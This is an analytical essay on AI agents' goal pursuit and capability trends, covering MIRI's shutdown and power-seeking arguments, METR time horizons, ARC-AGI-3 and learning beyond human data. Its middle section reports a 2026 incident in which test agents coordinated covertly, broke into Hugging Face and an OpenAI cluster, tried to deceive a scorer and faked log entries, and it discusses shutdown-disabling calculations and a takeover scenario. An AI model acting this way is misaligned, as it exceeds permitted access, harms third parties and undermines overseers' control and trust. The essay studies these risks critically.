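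This part of the argument is convincing, partly because it is close to true by definition. If pursuing a goal just means steering persistently towards an outcome, then any system that completes a year-long project has pursued one. The definition leaves open where the goal came from, how long it lasts and how far the system will go to reach it. Stockfish, for example, steers persistently towards winning at chess but does nothing to stop anyone from closing the program, because it searches only through chess moves. An agent with a browser and a code runner has many more actions available, including some commands that would affect its own off switch.

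### Shutdown and resources

MIRI asks readers to imagine an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. A person who wants to give the AI a different goal or is about to switch it off is also an obstacle, because either change would stop it from moving the ball. MIRI concludes that a capable AI wouldn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown. It would also tend to seek power and resources, since they help with almost any goal.

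Whether an agent gains by resisting shutdown depends on how likely it is to be caught. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an agent has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and none if it doesn't, and that there is a 20% chance its operators will switch it off. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it tries to disable the switch, the operators notice with probability d and shut it down at once, so its chance of success is 0.9 × (1 − d). Disabling the switch is the better choice whenever d is below 20%. The same goal could therefore lead a system skilled enough to avoid detection to disable the switch, even if a weaker system would leave it alone.

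But this calculation assumes that the agent's only goal is to move the ball. If its goal is to move the ball unless someone tells it to stop, then stopping when told also achieves the goal, and the agent gains nothing by disabling the switch. MIRI doubts that developers can reliably train a condition like this into a system. That doubt may be justified, but it is about training methods, and the difficulty of long projects doesn't support it.

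"Pursuing a goal" can also mean two things. An agent may keep working towards a goal that someone else set, perhaps by means that person would forbid. Or it may want something nobody assigned, and go on wanting it after the task is over. MIRI's argument from long tasks supports only the first kind of pursuit. Even an agent that resists shutdown may only be trying to finish its job and would stop once it had, although an agent with a year-long job could do a great deal of damage before then.

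MIRI separately argues that AI will have aims of its own because training tends to produce unpredictable stand-ins for whatever the developers reward. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that they now satisfy with junk food. If the comparison holds for AI, it applies as much to a system that works for a minute as to one that works for a year.

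### A capable AI that is not an agent

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living AI researchers, thinks developers could avoid the problem by building powerful AI that has no goals. In 2025 he and several colleagues proposed a design they call Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain the data it receives, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would work with probabilities, so the system would keep considering every explanation that fitted the evidence. If asked whether a drug would lower blood pressure, it might give a probability of 70%, without having any preference about the outcome.

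The proposal also uses the Scientist AI as a safeguard on AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit. The agent would pursue its goals as persistently as before, but only through actions that passed this check.

Bengio and his colleagues are right that understanding the world is a different ability from trying to change it. A weather model can forecast rain better than any person without preferring rain to sunshine. But their design would not do everything an agent does. A long research project involves choosing experiments, noticing when they have failed and changing course, and if the AI doesn't do this, people must do it at human speed.

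Capable AI need not be an agent, but anyone who wanted an agent's extra speed could quickly make a non-agent system part of one. A short program could ask the system which action is most likely to bring about some result, carry out the answer, and ask again. Engineers already make agents out of chatbots in roughly this way.

### Agents that stop when they have finished

By early 2026, people could compare these arguments with agents they used every day. Liron Shapira, a software engineer and podcast host who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, had begun using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It could finish jobs in half an hour that would once have taken him a whole weekend, and then it stopped and waited for his next instruction.

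Shapira told Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that he used to believe an AI told to make a cup of coffee would be liable to go on optimising the rest of the universe for the sake of the coffee. He now thought developers had found a way to build very useful agents that didn't do this, at least for the time being, and that it had been easier than he had expected. He called this a slight but significant change in his views. Byrnes was less impressed, because he expects the dangerous systems to be of a different, more ruthless kind.

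Shapira's experience is good evidence against a strong version of the worry, in which any system able to do a day's work will also resist being stopped. A weekend's programming always involves errors, so the agent must have been fairly persistent, yet it showed no sign of pursuing anything further once it had finished. But these were jobs it could finish, and an agent that has already reached its goal loses nothing by handing back control. The conflict MIRI describes arises when an agent runs out of permitted ways to reach its goal.

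### The Hugging Face incident

Many of OpenAI's agents reached that point in July 2026. The company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. But ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, and the test included no instruction to give up.

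Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied their software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

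Roughly 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran code on its servers, obtained login credentials and read some private data. No person had told them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that other agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and that a security alert on 19 July led staff to discover what had been happening. As a measure of how much the impossible tasks mattered, it reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident.

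The first public accounts portrayed the agents as almost innocent. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI didn't know it was hacking. It reported OpenAI's statement that the models had acted only to solve the test, and explained that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's technical report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

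Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents acknowledged, in the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, that the attack was outside their task. Some also questioned whether it was ethical. This rarely stopped them. One noted that breaking into outside systems was out of scope but decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it".

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So they set out to deceive the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked, and most were not after the answers. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 of the attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An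 attacker could give several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results carefully.

| Reason the agent expressed for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
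| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident, but it agrees that thoughts about the scorer kept many agents going days after they had the right flag. The attack gained the agents nothing, because the scorer OpenAI actually used didn't check their methods and they could have passed by submitting their flags.

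### Persistence, or something more?

The incident largely supports MIRI's argument from long tasks. The agents kept going when the permitted route was closed, and treated OpenAI's restrictions and another company's security as obstacles to get round. They also collected resources without a clear idea of how they would use them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it seemed generally useful. MIRI predicts this kind of behaviour on the grounds that resources help with most goals.

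Cotra also argued that habit alone couldn't explain the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had found that training rewarded some parts of the attack, such as probing the systems around a test for a way to cheat, but the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training, so they could not have learned the whole plan there. She compared them to people, who have instincts from evolution but also a general ability to plan, which they can use for goals evolution never rewarded, such as becoming a senator.

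The help the agents gave one another is harder to explain as persistence within a task. To learn more about the scorer, some agents had to run experiments likely to ruin their own attempts, and other agents persuaded them to volunteer, sometimes with considerable pressure. One agent got permission to run such a test on the condition that it accept "permadeath", and it went ahead. But another agent, which had prepared an experiment to help the group, deleted the experiment minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own result too high.

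Nobody at OpenAI had asked these agents to sacrifice their own tasks for a group, so in that sense they had acquired an aim of their own. That aim probably came from ordinary training. OpenAI trains some of its models to work in teams, and believes that this teamwork spread to settings where it had forbidden communication. Patel suggested that the agents might have learned to help each other from training with a shared reward. The agents also picked up goals from one another. In one case an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

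Nearly all the purposes the investigators describe trace back to passing the tests. One agent offered to help another partly for the intellectual value, but that is far from a private ambition that would outlast the job. The agents look more like a group that persuaded each other to cheat on the tests than like the single mind with one fixed goal that MIRI describes.

This offers little comfort, because the project could outlast the agents working on it. The agent that started the message board had a limited budget. It gave a full set of notes to a second agent, which had the same impossible task and a much larger budget and went on to direct hundreds of others. If agents can hand over unfinished work like this, a goal can last much longer than any one agent's task, even if no agent pursues anything beyond its own.

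There is much less evidence on whether the agents would have resisted shutdown. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. They had no warning and so no chance to resist. When Hugging Face revoked the remaining agents' access, some waited for it to be restored, and one told the others that a credential no longer worked.

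Many agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the records. These were small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. The researchers found very little reasoning about how to deceive people, but warn that they could have missed more. They relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

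More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the main attack joined it, but a few refused on ethical grounds. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. None of them alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that had considered doing so.

### The same model in two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, and an internal research model accounted for nearly all the rest. So a model that people were using as an ordinary assistant also took part in a criminal break-in when OpenAI tested it under different conditions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during these tasks and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software it has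 in ChatGPT.

This helps to reconcile the July experiment with Shapira's experience. Whether an agent stops seems to depend on its instructions, the software around it and whether it can do the task. Cotra thinks it mattered more that tasks were impossible than that they were about hacking. She told Patel about a biology task in which OpenAI's agent lacked a tool it needed and also broke out of its restrictions and cheated. In an earlier METR evaluation, a model accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks, then spent hours trying to break into METR's systems to get it running again. Nobody has tested her explanation by repeating the July experiment with other impossible tasks, because OpenAI has withdrawn the main model.

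In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra gives a personal view of the incident's seriousness that goes well beyond the joint report. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating was a single agent editing its own tests or looking up the answers. Compared with that, she writes, the July attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months the best agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then draw newer models into it and gradually take over the company's research.

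Cotra's percentage is hard to assess, since no one knows how long the scale is or whether progress along it will be steady. Her claim about the direction is better supported, because the agents of July cooperated in far larger numbers and on much longer projects than any reported before. The remaining step is to go from deceiving an automated scorer to deceiving people for months. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have tried this if they had been worried about human investigators. That is plausible, given how much effort they put into an imaginary check, and they wouldn't have needed ambitions of their own. A persistent agent might try to control a company simply because control would help it with its task.

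OpenAI now plans to reward its models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, it will weaken MIRI's claim that the same mechanism makes an AI both useful over long periods and dangerous. But an impossible task and a very hard one can look alike for a long time. An agent that stops too readily will abandon work it could have finished, and customers with long projects may prefer a competitor's agent that keeps trying.

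## How much of the gap have today's systems closed?

Customers will want an agent that keeps trying only if it often succeeds in the end. To succeed, it must be able to carry out long tasks and learn in situations unlike anything in its training. Critics long said that chatbots lacked both abilities. Researchers now test for them, and scores on both rose steeply in 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

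METR, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, measures how well AI systems handle long tasks by their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The system then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.

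METR fits the results with the curve S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where S is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which S is 50%. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.8, for example, an agent would succeed on about 75% of half-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and the agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon doesn't apply to intellectual work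 in general.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures up to Claude Opus 4.6. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which repeats a report by The Decoder.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
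| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 (METR's result) | At least 16 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

### Running out of hard tasks

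METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for Mythos Preview, because only 5 of the 228 took people that long. To find the point where success drops to 50%, it needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. With only five tasks, an agent that had a 50% chance on each would still succeed on at least four of them 19% of the time. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview and from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Lee reports that David Rein of METR insisted that its warnings about very noisy results were meant seriously.

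The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its larger set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called that set "nearly saturated". The "at least 16 hours" result therefore mostly shows that Mythos Preview had reached the top of the test.

Cheating makes the measurement even harder. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that later took part in the Hugging Face attack, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts. Counting them as successes rewards a skill the task was not meant to test, but if they are counted as failures, the result may understate what the model could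 do without cheating.

METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its new results, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that AI can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour year would take 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months. But that would be one person's year of work, and a superintelligence, as Soares and Yudkowsky define it, has to outperform whole organisations.

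### Do errors accumulate?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, has argued that LLMs are unsuited to long tasks because their errors accumulate. If each step fails with probability e, and every step has to be right, then n steps succeed with probability (1 − e)^n. A system that makes one error in a thousand steps would complete a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time, but a 10,000-step task only about once in 22,000 attempts. A system ten times more reliable would have about the same success rates on tasks ten times as long.

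The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the system cannot repair its errors. If the system notices and repairs a share r of its errors, its chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − r))^n. With r at 99%, it would get through 10,000 steps about 90% of the time. METR's original paper found that newer models were better at adapting to their mistakes.

Mistakes are unusually easy to fix in programming, since a failed test reveals them and a programmer can usually undo them, whereas an agent can't unsend an email. METR acknowledges that very few of its tasks carry a penalty for a single mistake. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* includes this point in a longer list of ways the tasks are unrealistic. The rising horizons are good evidence that errors needn't accumulate in software, but weaker evidence about work where a single mistake can't be undone.

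### One failure rate or many?

If errors did accumulate without repair, METR's results should follow a simple curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its 50% horizon would then be a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

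On this constant-rate model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He also found that a constant rate fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve did.

Claude Opus 4.5 fitted Ord's model much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. From that, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, only 0.09 times the 50% horizon. An agent that failed at a constant rate and succeeded on 80% of 27-minute tasks would succeed on only about 9% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, whereas Opus 4.5 succeeded on half.

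One explanation is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that survives the early stages has understood the problem. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which allows for this. It gives a success rate of 2^(−(t/T)^k) on a task of length t, where T is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and appears to fall if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant failure rate gives a success rate of 0.1%, the agents' k gives 6%, and the human k gives 20%.

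These results persuaded Ord to abandon the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that people still seemed to have an important advantage on very long tasks. Opus 4.5 puzzled him because its k was close to other agents' even though the gap between its two horizons suggested a value closer to that of humans. He thought noise might be the cause.

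But the same curve can appear when no failure rate falls. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent would succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. Nearly all the successes on long tasks would come from the easy kind, so the failure rate for all tasks combined would appear to fall sharply with length. Near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved many tasks and never solved many others, which suggests that such differences in difficulty are large. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

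*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's usual curve can't distinguish the two explanations when its β is 1 or less, and proposes using repeated attempts instead. If every task has its own constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If failure rates fall during a task, succeeding twice should be less likely. Zhao found that five leading models succeeded twice more often than constant failure rates would predict on METR's original tasks. This is evidence against falling failure rates, but it depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and the result on METR's newer tasks varies with how METR obtained the human times.

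The Opus 4.5 figures are therefore strong evidence against one failure rate for all tasks, and weak evidence that agents get more reliable as they go. This means nobody can use a single e in LeCun's argument to calculate when long tasks become impossible. It also means agents may be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate would give a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, while a k of 0.6 would give about 50 seconds. Ord calls such figures deeply uncertain, because METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

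Marcus's main objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is about reliability. He argues that METR's graph, which requires only 50% success, doesn't address reliable performance "at all". That goes too far, because METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours. But many jobs need far better than 80% reliability, and Marcus is right that METR has no data for that level.

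### Test tasks and ordinary work

Success on METR's tasks may also fail to carry over to real jobs. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often agents working on their own completed its researchers' tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

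In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that the METR graph badly misrepresents what AI can do. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the METR graph gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

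Part of this gap comes from whose work is timed. METR's testers are new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field may be as much as ten times faster. A task that takes a METR tester 40 hours could then take an OpenAI researcher four hours, and OpenAI's agents have a success rate close to 50% on tasks of roughly that length. The two sets of results may therefore be fairly consistent at a 50% success rate, but at 80%, a tenfold adjustment still leaves a gap of three or four times. Naam's OpenAI figure also depends on his own correction for unclear and unsolvable tasks, though that correction favours the agents.

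Other realistic tests also produce low scores. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a report from the Turkish technology site Tamindir, says that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks within the eight-hour limit. GPT-6 Astra completed 9.6%, and every model scored zero in law. In the finance tasks, an agent had to find what it needed among thousands of files. Some failures had little to do with ability, because safety filters blocked Astra and Opus 5.5 in certain fields. The start-ups that wrote the tasks also sell training data to AI companies, so they benefit when a test exposes weaknesses.

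METR's November update found a similar weakness in judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and METR's original tasks were all of that kind. Agents have closed much of the gap on long tasks whose results software can check, but much less of it on tasks that require deciding what a good result would be.

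### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with something new, which a long task does not necessarily do. It is a set of small computer games released in March 2026 by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that players have to discover the rules and the goal by exploring. A player might try each control, notice that one moves a block, find that the block opens a door, and guess that the exit is behind it. Earlier versions of the test presented fixed puzzles with worked examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the interactive version requires new abilities, including exploration, planning, memory and working out what the goal is.

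To get a high score, an AI must finish a game in few actions. The test's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes dividing the human baseline for actions by the number the AI takes, then squaring the result. If the baseline for a level is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. The count includes every action spent exploring on the first attempt, so a system that tries everything will score badly even if it eventually wins.

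People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% at the launch in March, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra got two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The foundation ran the same model with two different harnesses to get these scores. A harness is the software around the model, which here determines how much of the earlier play the model sees. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long record of play. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and took 51.7% fewer actions on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

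The lower score is the fair one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since rivals can't use OpenAI's software. The higher one better reflects what OpenAI can build, because a working product also includes software around the model. On either score, the claim that these systems can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game is out of date.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond games. Live Science reports the foundation's warning that a perfect score doesn't prove AGI, because the games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same position always has the same effect. A new employee, by contrast, has to learn a workplace where colleagues change their minds, feedback arrives months late and there is no clear signal that a task is complete. Companies can also train their systems on games of a similar style, which makes each new game less unfamiliar.

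### Learning that lasts

Astra's parameters, like a chatbot's, stay fixed while it plays. A system with continual learning would keep learning from experience after training, so that each job improved its work on the next. METR's human timings give some idea of how much this could help. METR says a two-hour task in its set is one that a new hire or freelancer with no prior knowledge of the project could do in two hours. If someone familiar with the work can be up to ten times faster, that difference is roughly what a person gains from months in the job. An agent without continual learning or a good substitute starts every job with no more familiarity than a new hire has.

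Saved notes are the simplest substitute. In the Hugging Face incident, a set of notes was enough for one agent to take over another's unfinished work, and Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that good record-keeping can make a large difference within a single game. Notes work well for facts and instructions, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software has to find the right note when it's needed. Much of what experienced people know is also hard to put into words. An editor who spots a weak paragraph at a glance could write pages of advice without passing on that skill.

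Retraining can change the parameters themselves. A company collects examples of successful and failed work, trains the model on them and releases a new version. Every copy of that version then has the lessons immediately, which no human apprenticeship can match. But the company retrains on its own schedule, after engineers have chosen the examples, rather than when the agent needs to learn something. Training on new material can also damage skills the model already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

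Some critics consider continual learning the missing ability. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concluded from the ARC-AGI-3 preview that even systems good at fixed puzzles lacked the independent learning central to human intelligence. Astra's results have since made that conclusion out of date for learning within a game, but not for learning that lasts. *Agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an economic version of the argument using Ord's half-life. An agent would need 1,024 attempts on average to succeed once at a task ten half-lives long, so the cost of success grows exponentially with the task's length, while a person's wages grow only in proportion to the hours worked. Cheaper computing hardly helps, so the post concludes that agents need longer half-lives. Its author thinks this will require a breakthrough in continual learning, which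 some people place 5 to 20 years away.

The post is right that longer horizons matter more than cheaper attempts, but its claim that cost grows exponentially with task length assumes a constant failure rate, an assumption Ord has since withdrawn. The claim that longer horizons require continual learning fits the record poorly. METR's 50% horizon grew about 180-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 because companies trained new models and built better software around them.

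The critics' case is stronger for work that depends on years of unwritten experience, such as a chemist's sense of which experiments are worth running. METR's tasks are self-contained by design, and an ARC-AGI-3 game takes one sitting, so neither measures whether an agent gets better at a job by doing it. Testing that would require keeping the same agent in one workplace for months and comparing its hundredth project with its first.

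## Can a system trained on human writing surpass humans?

An agent that can't learn on the job depends on its training, and the largest part of that training has traditionally been text that people wrote. Many critics think a model that learns to reproduce human writing can at best match the people who wrote it. In their view, it may write like a doctor, a lawyer and a physicist, and so cover more subjects than any one of them, but it won't discover anything that none of them knew.

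Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give a historical version of this objection. David Silver led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, helped found the field. An AI trained 300 years ago on human thought and expert answers might have reasoned about physical problems in Newton's terms, and one trained 1,000 years ago might have reasoned in religious terms. More text from the same period would not have taught either of them quantum mechanics, because physicists needed new experiments to discover it. Silver and Sutton write that relying on human ratings also usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", because a system can't discover a better strategy if the raters don't see its value.

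### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The objection assumes that pre-training rewards a model for writing as people do, when in fact it rewards prediction. Over a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the model's average penalty for its predictions is:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln P(token t | all earlier tokens)

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that predicting text can demand more ability than writing it did. Someone who writes "8633 = 89 × 97" can start with the two primes and multiply them, but the model is given 8633 first and has to find the factors. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but no known method would let an ordinary computer factor the product in a practical amount of time.

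The results section of a scientific paper is a more realistic case. Suppose a paper describes a drug trial and then reports that the drug lowered blood pressure. The researchers only had to run the trial and record the result, but the model must assign that result a probability from the description alone. If a good pharmacologist would have given it a 60% chance, a model that does equally well gets a penalty of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. A model with a better grasp of physiology might give it 90%, for a penalty of about 0.11. So training still rewards improvement after the model has surpassed the pharmacologist.

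A model that overstates its confidence gets a higher average penalty. If 70% of trials that fit the description succeed, a model that always predicts a 70% chance of success has an average penalty of 0.61, and one that always predicts 90% has an average of 0.76. The lowest possible penalty depends on how predictable the trials are, not on how well humans can predict them.

This shows that the objective has no ceiling at the human level, which defeats the simplest form of the objection. It doesn't show that training will take a model past that level. Yudkowsky called the task "harder than being an actual human", and readers replied that almost any task has room above human performance. Calculating the digits of pi has no upper limit either, but that doesn't determine how far a particular program will get. Sentences that nobody could have guessed are also a small part of what people write.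 A network of limited size can lower its average penalty much more easily by getting better at the ordinary ones, at least at first.

A model can be superhuman at prediction without its output showing it. One that predicted amateur chess perfectly would play like an amateur if asked for a move, blunders included. Yudkowsky compares such a system to an actress who plays a character's mistakes without being prone to them herself.

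A predictor can do somewhat better than the people whose writing it learned from if it always picks the most likely continuation. Suppose amateurs find the right move in some position 40% of the time and spread the other 60% roughly evenly over a dozen bad moves. The right move is then the most common one, so a model that always chose the most common move would outplay the amateurs. But this only removes mistakes that differ from person to person, and the model will still make any mistake that most amateurs make.

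### Learning from results

One of Yudkowsky's readers remarked that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because companies had stopped training their models on prediction alone. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks scores an answer by whether it is right, regardless of whether a person would have written it.

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that surpassed every human after three days of playing itself, is the best-known precedent. For each position, its network estimated who would win and gave each move a probability. A search program then explored the promising moves several turns ahead and chose better moves than the network did alone. After each game, training adjusted the network to better predict the search's choices and the actual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. In their 2017 *Nature* paper, Silver and his colleagues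 also trained a similar network to imitate expert players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played Go worse.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess. According to Silver and Sutton, it discovered fundamentally new strategies in both games and changed how people play them. A system can go beyond human knowledge when it learns from a score that humans don't set.

Language is much harder than Go to learn from scratch. When an untrained network plays Go against itself, every game has a winner, so it always has a result to learn from. A network that began by writing random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof to learn from. Reinforcement learning for LLMs therefore starts from a pre-trained model, which already gets some answers right.

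The arithmetic of GRPO, a widely used training method, shows why those early successes matter. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each gets a reward r of 1 or 0. Each attempt then gets an advantage, (r − mean)/standard deviation, calculated over the group. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and, as *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains, the parameters don't change. With a success rate of one in 1,000, that happens in more than 99% of groups. Because the model depends on human text for its early successes, that text may also limit what it can learn.

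### Sutton's case against LLMs

Sutton thinks that starting with human text is a mistake. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he told Patel that LLMs learn what a person did in a given situation, so they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He regards having a goal as the essence of intelligence, and he doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. He also argues that LLMs don't adjust when a conversation takes an unexpected turn. A squirrel learns about its world by trying things and seeing what happens, without anyone showing it the correct action. Sutton thinks that fully understanding squirrels would take researchers most of the way to human intelligence.

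Patel asked why companies couldn't start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Systems built this way had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Sutton accepted that such a system has the goal of finding the proof, but he said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves.

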